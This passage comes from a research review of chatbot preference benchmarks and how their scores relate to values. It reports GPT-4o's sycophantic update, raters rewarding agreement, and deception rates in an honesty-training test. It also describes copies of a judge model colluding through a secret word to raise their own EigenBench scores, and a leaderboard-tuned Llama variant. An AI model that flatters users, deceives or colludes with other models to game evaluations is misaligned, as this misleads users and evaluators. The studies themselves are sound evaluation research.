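Voters on Chatbot Arena tend to vote against refusals, while the people who labeled HH-RLHF gave lower ratings to answers that complied with illegal requests. The two groups saw different prompts, but they were also made up of different people. A general preference score averages only the choices of the people who took part.

### Who the voters are

Arena counts more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. The site, then called LMArena, described its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the votes released for research identify voters only by the language of their prompts. More votes reduce random error, but they don't make the voters more representative. If programmers voted ten times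 as often as nurses, 82 million votes would give a precise average that mostly reflected programmers' preferences.

Grouping voters by language alone shows some disagreement. For each pair of models, Khalaf and colleagues calculated the chance that two language groups, picked in proportion to their votes, prefer different models. The chance was highest for five pairs, at 42–47%, usually because English speakers disagreed with groups such as Chinese, Polish or Russian speakers. However, a model may lose in Polish simply because it writes poor Polish.

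For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK by age, ethnic and political group, and weighted the results to match the census. Each participant talked to two unnamed models simultaneously, then compared them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so some of these differences are due to chance, but chance should affect all three kinds of group about equally.

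Democrats and Republicans ranked the models only slightly differently, which suggests that the models' political stances decided few votes. Either few conversations gave the models a reason to take a stance, or the models took similar ones. The same two explanations are possible for the participants' answers about trust, ethics and safety. They declared a tie on that criterion 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner.

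### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples from the UK and US roughly matched to the census. Participants first described their values and how they wanted AI to behave. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt, in 50 words or fewer to limit the influence of length. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

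The ranking of models varied with who rated them and with the subject. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts could be due to chance, since the ranking of the top ten also varied between random samples of 100 people.

The researchers tested how the choice of voters affects who gains and who loses by letting random groups of participants pick one model for everybody. In the US, groups of 100 men tended to pick worse models for the population than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white participants picked better models for the population on average, but worse ones for people who weren't white. US participants rated even the most popular model highest only 45% of the time when its answer was among the four they saw.

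Individual choices are noisy, so that figure doesn't mean that 55% of people have a settled preference for something else. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later and had them talk to four models, then both rate and rank the models. A participant's top-rated and top-ranked models matched only 68.8% of the time, although each person did both in one sitting.

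PRISM-X also tested how much is lost by averaging preferences and ignoring individual differences. The researchers trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and another that adapted to each person's own ratings. Participants, who didn't know which version was which, chose the personal version's first answer in 31.8% of trials, the pooled version's in 28.5% and the original model's in 22.0%. In the rest, they chose the answer of a version that only had a description of the user in its prompt. Most of the improvement therefore came from preferences that people shared, which is good evidence that an average can serve many of them fairly well. But PRISM contains a median of only 19 comparisons per person, so the personal version had little data to learn from, and the answers in those comparisons may not have differed much in values.

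### Community Alignment

Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured whether models' answers vary as much as people's preferences do in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers picked three answers to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, and the fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's usual answer.

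Most of the prompts used one of two scales derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. A traditional answer to someone struggling with a loss might offer the support of faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time. Secular or self-expressive answers counted as 1, balanced ones as 0.5, and traditional or security-focused ones as 0. Each person's position on each scale was their average score.

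In every country, people's positions clustered around the middle but extended well into all four corners. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales. In English, the answers from all 21 models fell almost entirely on the secular, self-expressive side, in a region that covered only 41% of people's positions. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved the other way in Hindi.

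The comparison probably exaggerates how much people differ. If the prompts were split evenly between the two scales, each person's position on one scale is based on only about seven choices, so someone who chose at random would often end up some distance from the middle. Chance can't explain the models' positions, because each is an average of many more answers and they all lean the same way.

This uniformity limits what anyone can learn from votes. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. When they asked for four answers with diverse values, 60% did. They also tried to train models toward each end of the two scales using PRISM's prompts. Training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, hardly changed the models. After training on diverse answers from a single model, the trained versions won roughly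 70–90% of comparisons on the intended value.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers. PRISM doesn't allow this because only one person judged the answers to each prompt.

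### Whose judgments a model judge matches

A model judge's ratings also match some people's better than others'. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was on a five-step scale, then compared the results with ratings from 971 people. They compared whole distributions of ratings because an average can hide disagreement. In one example, four men and four women gave a Reddit comment the same average rating for offensiveness. The men all chose the second or third step, while two of the women called it not offensive at all, one chose the middle step and one called it very offensive.

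The models matched white and college-educated raters best, and men and women about equally well. For models with chat training, the gap between how well they matched white raters and Black raters averaged 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving 19% of the ratings by one step.

Telling a judge whom to represent often backfired. Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the chat models to answer as a Black rater raised their ratings by 0.080 and made them match Black raters less well. Telling them to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039, although women hardly differed from the average. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the models were following a stereotype of each group.

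Other studies agree only in part. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) also found that models' judgments of what is reasonable were closest to those of white and more educated people, but also closer to those of older people and men. Most of the chat models in Occhipinti and colleagues' study matched the youngest raters best. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that the best-matched group varied by model. The reward models Elle tested were closest to people with less formal education. A developer therefore can't assume that a new judge will match the same groups as an old one.

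These studies used ratings and survey questions rather than choices between two chatbots. In PRISM-X, which is closer to a preference benchmark, GPT-4o received each participant's profile and four conversations and ranked the models on the participant's behalf. The model strengths estimated from its rankings correlated at 0.99 with those from the human rankings, but GPT-4o identified a participant's favorite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

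### What averaging does with disagreement

Suppose three chatbots answer the question about assisted dying. Chatbot A argues for legalization, B sets out both sides, and C argues against it. Sixty percent of the voters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
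| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each rival head to head, but B has the highest average win rate. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that ordinary preference learning follows this rule when the data have *hidden context*, meaning they leave out something that affects people's choices, such as who is choosing. When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by average win rate, because the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. In this example, the fitted model predicts that B beats A about 58% of the time, although 60% of voters prefer A. Khalaf and colleagues likewise warn that a model that wins every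 head-to-head comparison need not come first on a leaderboard.

B's victory also depends on C. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%, though no voter has changed their mind.

A benchmark with a fixed baseline uses less information than a Borda count, because it counts only how many voters prefer each answer to the baseline's. Suppose 60% of voters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the baseline's answer is B, A comes first with 60%. If it is C, B comes first with 100%. If it is A, B and C tie at 40%, even though every voter prefers B to C.

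One could argue that B should win because no voter ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Broad acceptability may matter more than majority support for a chatbot that everyone shares. But a developer who sees only the scores can't tell whether B is everyone's favorite or a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, so that a wide range indicates possible disagreement.

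Khalaf and colleagues instead propose offering a mix of models, chosen to protect the group that it serves worst. In the example, offering A or B with equal probability wins at least 25% of comparisons in both groups, whatever the rival. If only one of them is offered and the other is the rival, it loses every comparison in the group that prefers the rival. On LMArena's votes, a method using only the pooled results selected Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, while one that protected each language group selected four models. The second method needs to know each voter's group, but LMArena's public data identify groups only by language.

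### Preferences and values

Even a fair count of preferences might not measure what people value. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) points out that people sometimes want things that would harm themselves or others, and that they choose without all the relevant information. Gabriel therefore prefers to align AI with values. Because people disagree about values too, Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that they could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. These might be principles that already have wide support, such as human rights, principles that people would choose without knowing their own place in society, or principles selected by a fair democratic process.

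Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the more general objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people form preferences by weighing values and reasons, and that a ranking leaves out most of this. One voter may choose the argument for assisted dying out of respect for autonomy, and another out of compassion for people in pain. Their votes are identical, but their different reasons may lead them to disagree about drug laws. Some people may also be unable to weigh autonomy against the protection of frail patients on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to hold an AI system to standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects would have to agree on.

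A defender of voting can reply that observed choices are at least public, so anyone with the data can repeat the count instead of trusting a company's or a philosopher's account of what people value.

PRISM offers some support for the claim that choices represent values poorly. The qualities participants called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that their two-year-old description of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences, so their stated principles seem more stable than their choice of a favorite model. Participants also rated more sycophantic conversations higher, even after the analysis accounted for length and several other traits. But people can misdescribe what they value, and the models in PRISM may have differed too little for anyone to act on their principles.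 Community Alignment suggests that choices can be more informative when the answers do differ in values, so the objection applies more strongly to the votes collected so far than to voting in general.

Gabriel's hope for shared principles also gets mixed support. PRISM's participants largely agreed that AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of an AI reflecting their own values at 54 on average, and their answers varied widely. Agreement that a chatbot should be factual doesn't settle what it should tell someone who asks about assisted dying. Still, a survey records only what people think before they have heard each other's reasons, and Gabriel asks what they could accept afterwards.

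The defender's premise is only partly true, because LMArena shares just a portion of its votes and outsiders can't repeat the full count. Even when anyone can count the votes, as with A, B and C, the winner depends on whether we follow the majority, average the win rates or protect the group that would otherwise do worst. Choosing among those rules requires a principle about how to treat people who disagree, which the votes don't provide.

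## Cases where values and general scores can be compared

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had 1,002 American adults propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They trained one model on the rules with the widest support and another on Anthropic's own rules, then had people compare the two. This is one of the few cases in which a model's values or manner changed and someone also measured general preference, and in most of those cases the judges were people.

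### Two sets of written rules

The public's rules had to appeal to people who otherwise disagreed. A program sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each rule by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A rule with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.72, just short of the 0.723 cutoff. About half of the ideas that passed also appear in Anthropic's rules, but the public's rules put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

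Both models learned through Constitutional AI, in which a model chooses between pairs of answers according to written principles and then trains on those choices, and only the principles differed. For the preference scores, paid American raters talked to two models at once and chose the answer they preferred at each turn, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. A third model, Claude Instant 1.2, was the zero point for the scores.

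| Measure | Public's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, judged by people (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, judged by people (Elo) | 0 | 22 |
| MMLU | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2–3 points lower for every group | 2–3 points higher for every group |

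Two Elo points correspond to a win rate of 50.3%, so the raters saw practically no difference in helpfulness. The 22 points for harmlessness correspond to 53%. Huang and colleagues call this gap "only just" significant, but it may fall short of that. Each score has an uncertainty of about 9 points. If these are standard errors, the gap is 1.7 times its own standard error, slightly below the usual threshold of about 2. The direction of the gap is also a little unclear, because the paper's table labels the row "harmfulness", while in the text a higher score is better.

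The other tests did find differences. BBQ asks questions that lack the information needed to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The model with the public's rules did so less often. It also seems to have declined more questions about political opinions, which made it less like every political group without moving it to the left or right. It was more forthcoming than the model with Anthropic's rules on controversial questions with a factual answer. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists consider the landing real, while the other model refused to answer.

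A developer who saw only the helpfulness scores would have considered the two models interchangeable. But equal scores were likely, since both models had learned helpfulness from the same human feedback and half of their principles overlapped. The harmlessness scores are more interesting because the raters were judging something close to a value. If the raters favored either model, it was the one with more social bias, so the harmlessness scores and the bias measure would have ranked the models in opposite orders, even though both relate to values. There was also no direct test of whether either model followed its rules.

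### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's offline evaluations before the release, which covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good. A small number of users who tried the model also seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluations and user data. None of the tests it required before a release tracked sycophancy.

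People judged the update in the user trial, but OpenAI doesn't say who or what scored the offline evaluations. The episode is the clearest known case of preference measures failing to stop a change that the developer's own principles discourage. OpenAI published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or how much more sycophantic it was. The update also combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data, so users may have liked it for reasons unrelated to flattery.

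In an early explanation, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over such problems even when user trials look good.

### Whether raters reward agreement

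If people's ratings generally favor agreement, any score based on them will tend to reward a sycophantic model. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in the human choices from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded how much each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. It also classified the user's claim, using categories such as valid, contested and invalid. The figures below are the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

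| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, both answers agreed with the user equally. Where they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is reasonable, because the user was right. The 23.4 for Chatbot Arena is the worrying figure, because voters there leaned strongly toward agreement even when the grader considered the user's moral claim invalid. That judgment is open to dispute, although the grader's decisions about inappropriate agreement matched the majority of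 three researchers on 92% of a sample.

Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way on the same kind of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the difference comes partly from what each project asked people to do. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick a favorite, while Community Alignment's annotators may judge answers with values more in mind. The paired answers in Community Alignment also differed less in how much they agreed with the user, and 70% of pairs were tied on this measure.

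A model could therefore raise its Chatbot Arena score by becoming more agreeable, but probably not by a huge amount. If agreement itself caused people's choices, a model that always agreed more than its rival would win about 59% of comparisons, a lead of roughly 60 Elo points. The true effect could be smaller, because when the user is right, the more agreeable answer may also be the more accurate one.

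Models seem to learn most of their sycophancy before preference training, the stage at which developers would expect them to learn it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied three sycophancy tests to three open models at each stage of their training. The stage before preference training is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. After that stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. *Value Drifts* (2025) found a similar pattern for models' stances, which supervised fine-tuning largely set and preference training barely changed.

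Feuer and colleagues found that preference training can greatly raise Arena-Hard scores, so large gains on that benchmark may come with little change in a model's values in either direction. This inference draws on separate experiments on different models and needs a direct test. It is also compatible with OpenAI's account, because adding a strong new reward for user approval may have a larger effect than the standard training of an open model.

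### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In the same month as the GPT-4o update, Meta announced its open model Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, but that score was for an "experimental chat version", according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The experimental version had ranked second. The downloadable version ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which adds that score differences between models were often marginal.

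People cast the votes behind both ranks. To find out how the two versions differed, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used a language model to annotate their answers. LMArena had released the experimental version's answers, so the researchers ran the public version on the same prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. Their measure of a trait's *strength* is

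strength = κ × relevance

where relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator chose one of the answers, and κ is how far those choices match a model beyond chance. If *p* is the share of these choices that fall on the experimental version, κ is 2*p* − 1. The strength is then simply the share of all pairs in which the experimental version showed more of the trait, minus the share in which the public version did.

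The two models share a name, but their answers were very different. The experimental version scored 0.97 for being more verbose, so its answer was wordier in at least 97% of pairs. It also scored 0.96 for using more bold and italic text and 0.95 for an enthusiastic tone, but −0.75 for being concise and −0.14 for following the requested output format.

Voters reward several of these traits. Findeis and colleagues calculated the same measure for 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 2024, comparing each trait with the human votes. Structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) were most strongly linked to winning, ahead of factual correctness (0.11), and conciseness was most strongly linked to losing (−0.09). A benchmark with a model judge would probably have favored the experimental version as well. On another dataset, verbosity scored 0.38 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, slightly higher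 than with the human annotators (0.30 to 0.37).

The two Mavericks differed greatly in both manner and rank, whereas the two models in the constitution experiment differed in social bias but had almost the same helpfulness score. The traits that most separated the Mavericks, such as enthusiasm and the use of bold text, are not values. The two models hardly differed (−0.03) in acknowledging their limitations or uncertainty, which was the measured trait closest to honesty. The experimental version's rank is therefore poor evidence that it had better values.

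The manner of the answers may not explain the whole gap, because Meta's customization could also have improved their content. With style control, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth, according to The Decoder. That adjustment did not account for enthusiasm, but a later version, described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also controls for the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.

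### Experiments that change a model's opinions or character

A cleaner test would be to train opposite opinions into two copies of one model and compare their general scores. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 did the training, but apparently none reported a general win rate from a model judge alongside the measure of the opinion or trait.

The closest study is *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026). The researchers wrote left-leaning and right-leaning answers to the same 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose, and trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. The copies also differed on subjects absent from the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment. On questions from American opinion surveys, scored without a judge, the partisan score was +0.05 for the original model, +0.07 for the left-leaning copy and +0.01 for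 the right-leaning one. The changes in answers to open questions were more alarming. When asked what it thought about various groups of people, the right-leaning copy expressed extreme views in 28% of its answers, while the original model expressed none.

Both copies stayed within one percentage point of the original on GSM8K. A mathematics test can therefore miss a change that many users would find unacceptable, but this was expected and is little evidence of what a preference benchmark would detect. The leanings also spread to everyday subjects such as food and vacation planning. If that is typical, a change in values could affect more than the few percent of AlpacaEval prompts that directly involve them, and a general score might be somewhat more sensitive to the change than the number of those prompts suggests.

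Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained Qwen3 14B to treat matching requests from the left and right alike, such as requests to criticize socialism and capitalism. GPT-5.5 judged the results. The model's score for even-handed framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for substantive help rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The researchers conclude that the training preserves overall helpfulness, but the helpfulness scores in their main results come from political prompts. Even within politics, a single score would be a poor guide, because a model that hedges on everything scores well on framing and badly on help, while a model that argues whatever the user asks for does the reverse.

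Other experiments measured different things. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained personas such as "loving" into three open models and reports win rates from a model judge, but the judge had to pick the more coherent answer, not the better one. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) lowered the importance that three models gave to one chosen value from a standard psychological list of ten, and tracked how much the models' ratings of the other nine changed.

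Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with a judge whose instructions emphasized either a value, such as supportiveness or social harmony, or its opposite. They first tested 20 values they had picked as likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. For all 20, the copy trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than the copy trained to show its opposite, by 2.95 percentage points on average. With 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Training a model to show an admirable-sounding value can therefore make it more sycophantic, depending on how the judge's instructions describe that value.

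An older experiment does include a general score from a model judge. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to make models more honest by training them to process sentences about themselves and about others in similar ways internally. In their main test, the model and a burglar named Bob want to steal the same expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. Naming the wrong room counts as deception. The general score comes from MT-Bench, which they ran before and after the training.

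| Model | Deceptive answers | MT-Bench mark (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% → 17.3% | 7.26 → 7.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% → 9.4% | 8.81 → 8.40 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% → 2.7% | 8.96 → 8.50 |

Judging by MT-Bench scores alone, the training did nothing for one model and made the other two slightly worse, yet deception fell sharply in all three. This reduction was rather narrow, however. In a treasure-hunt variation, Mistral still deceived Bob in 99.7% of cases. It is also debatable whether telling a burglar where to find the valuables is an improvement in values. Even this experiment doesn't include a win rate.

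### What a direct test would need

The GPT-4o update is a convincing counterexample to the claim that good preference results guarantee good values, and one counterexample is enough to refute that claim. It doesn't show how often models get good preference results without good values. The GPT-4o and Maverick cases became known because something went wrong in public, whereas an update that improved both a model's behavior and its scores would have attracted little attention. In both cases, the developer also changed several things at once. Direct evidence about model judges is weaker still, since the only case with a judge's general score tested a single type of deception.

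Graham and colleagues' two economics models would be a good starting point for a better test, because they were trained on answers to the same questions in the same style. A judge could compare them on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. If one model's true win rate were 55%, a test of that size would detect the difference about 80% of the time. A result close to 50% would mean that the benchmark can barely distinguish two models with opposite politics. A clear win for either model would be harder to interpret, and researchers would first have to check that the two models' answers were still equally long and careful.

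The same test would also need human voters, because a judge might have a political leaning that people don't share. Including a difference that voters are known to notice would help too, such as one model refusing more readily than another. Refusals affected Arena scores substantially when Movva and colleagues reversed votes on unsafe requests. If scores changed with refusals but not with politics, developers would know that the benchmark responds to some values but not to political ones.

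## Tests aimed at particular values and opinions

Several newer tests name a particular value or political standard for the judge to apply, and some also use prompts written to bring it out. A judge asked which of two answers is better can choose the tidier one, but tidiness should not matter if the judge is asked which is kinder. Most of these tests still use language models as judges. One of them, EigenBench, also still compares answers in pairs, so it can help show how much of the trouble with general scores comes from not naming a specific criterion.

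### How EigenBench works

EigenBench ranks models by how well their answers fit a written statement of values, called a constitution. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) used three constitutions: universal kindness, conservatism and deep ecology, a philosophy that values nature for its own sake. The one for kindness has eight criteria, such as respect for the dignity of all beings. The test has six steps:

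1. Two models answer the same question, usually one from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They don't see the constitution or know that anyone will judge them.
2. A judge, which is also one of the tested models, reads the constitution and comments on each answer separately.
3. The judge then picks an answer or declares a tie on each criterion. It reads the pair in both orders, and opposite choices count as a tie.
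4. A version of the Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into strengths. Each judge *i* has a list of numbers *u* for how much it cares about different aspects of the constitution, and each model *j* has a list *v* for how strongly it shows them. The strength of *j* in the eyes of *i* is e^(*u*·*v*), where *u*·*v* multiplies the lists item by item and adds up the results.
5. From the strengths, a program estimates how often each judge would pick each model's answer as the best of all. These shares form the *trust matrix*, with a row for each judge and a column for each model.
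6. A model's final score is the average of its column, weighted by the judges' own final scores.

If *T*ᵢⱼ is judge *i*'s trust in model *j*, the last step requires scores *t* that satisfy

*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ *T*ᵢⱼ

Exactly one set of scores that adds up to 1 satisfies this definition, even though it looks circular. The program starts with equal weights, calculates the scores, uses them as the new weights and repeats until the scores stop changing. The result is the leading eigenvector of the matrix, which gives the benchmark its name. Google's PageRank ranked web pages in a similar way, giving more weight to links from highly ranked pages.

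An invented example with three models shows what the weighting does.

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| B | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Plain average | 38.3% | 48.3% | 13.3% |
| Weighted score | 49.8% | 43.5% | 6.7% |

B has the highest unweighted average because C rates it very highly. But A and B both rate C's answers poorly, so C's ratings get a weight of only 6.7%, and A comes first after weighting.

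The weighting assumes that a kinder model is also a better judge of kindness. Chang and colleagues think this is likely for kindness but less likely for a trait like plain speaking. Models can also raise their scores by favoring one another. When the researchers told copies of GPT-4.1 mini to use a secret word and to prefer answers containing it, the copies' scores rose quickly as more of them were added to the test.

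### The same format with a different criterion

Eight models took the test with all three constitutions. The scores are on an Elo scale with 1500 as the midpoint.

| Model | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 1505 | 1530 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1520 | 1482 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1489 | 1505 | 1450 |
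| Grok 4 | 1484 | 1529 | 1426 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 |

Kimi K2 ranks first for deep ecology and last for conservatism, while Grok 4 ranks last for deep ecology and first for conservatism. Across all eight models, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.8. The models answered the same kind of question each time without seeing the constitution, so the difference must come mainly from what the judges looked for. A general preference score would have hidden this difference by putting the models in a single order. Pairwise comparisons can therefore detect differences in values, and the lack of a specific criterion limits general benchmarks more than the pairwise format does.

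Testing for a particular value requires prompts that involve it. Few AskReddit questions are about ecology, so the judges declared many ties on that constitution and its scores were less certain. The choice of prompts also affected the kindness scores. When five of the models answered questions from chatbot users instead of Reddit, Grok 4 gained 91 points and rose from fourth to second, while Claude 4 Sonnet lost 70. Rewording the constitution had much less effect. Each of the five models wrote its own version of the conservatism constitution, and each model's scores had a standard deviation of at most 16 points across the versions.

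This format produces relative scores, so Llama 4 Maverick's 1435 means that the judges found it less kind than the others, not that it was unkind. A general test with a fixed baseline has the same limitation.

A judge could also reward a warm tone rather than kindness. Chang and colleagues tested a "loving" copy of Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the method from *Open Character Training*. It scored 1573 on a constitution for that trait, against 1426 for the original, so the score rises when a model changes in the intended direction. But the training presumably also made the wording more affectionate, and a judge that responded only to endearments might have given similar scores. The result is therefore evidence of sensitivity but not of invariance, the two parts of the validity test.

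The check against human judges is encouraging but small. Seven people, including some of the researchers, each used about 50 scenarios to compare the eight models' answers on the kindness criteria. The researchers calculated how each person and each model judge would divide 100% of their trust among the eight models, then measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in their shares. The average distance was 0.313 both between two people and between a person and a model judge, where 0 means identical shares.

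The figure for people is too low because the printed formula includes each person's zero distance from themselves. Without those zeros it is 0.366, which would mean that the models matched people better than people matched one another. That probably reflects noise in the human lists, since 50 scenarios cover each of the 28 pairs of models fewer than two times on average. A distance of 0.313 is also not small, since the final kindness scores are only 0.19 away from a list that rates all eight models as equally kind. Conservatism and deep ecology had no human check.

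### Separating a value from a surface preference

EigenBench specifies which value its judges should look for. Ordinary preference data doesn't specify a value, and a person's choices may fit more than one explanation. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of them are family doctors. An assistant might learn from these choices that the patient wants clear explanations or that they want a family doctor.

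In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test that forces a model to choose between two such explanations. The prompt first shows 5, 20 or 40 choices that a user made between AI agents. Each agent combines a value with a surface trait, and the same combination always wins. For example:

- In the examples, the user always prefers an agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally.
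- In the final question, one agent avoids harm and writes informally, while the other is fair and writes formally.

The model predicts which agent the user will choose. The benchmark's main measure is the share of predictions that follow the value instead of the surface trait. This share averaged 0.30 across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest rate, 0.23, and Gemini 2.0 Flash the highest, 0.40. More examples made no difference, and reasoning step by step lowered the average to 0.25. An explicit instruction to follow the deeper value raised it only to 0.33.

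The tendency is strong, but it isn't clear that the predictions were mistakes. Both explanations fit the user's earlier choices perfectly, so those choices alone can't show which is right. A comparison with people would help, but the study's human participants had an easier task. They knew which value the user preferred, and 91% of their predictions followed it. The models also did well when the researchers told them which values were involved, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from examples. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and later ones may do better.

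The benchmark tests how a model interprets somebody else's choices, so a model could get a perfect score without holding any of these values itself. It is only indirectly relevant to preference benchmarks. If the answers that respect a patient's wishes are usually also tidier, a reward model trained on people's votes could learn to reward tidiness instead of respect for those wishes. A researcher couldn't tell from the votes which it had learned, but could find out by using the same swap and having the reward model score a tidy answer that overrides the patient's wishes and a less tidy one that respects them.

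### Ranking the values within one model

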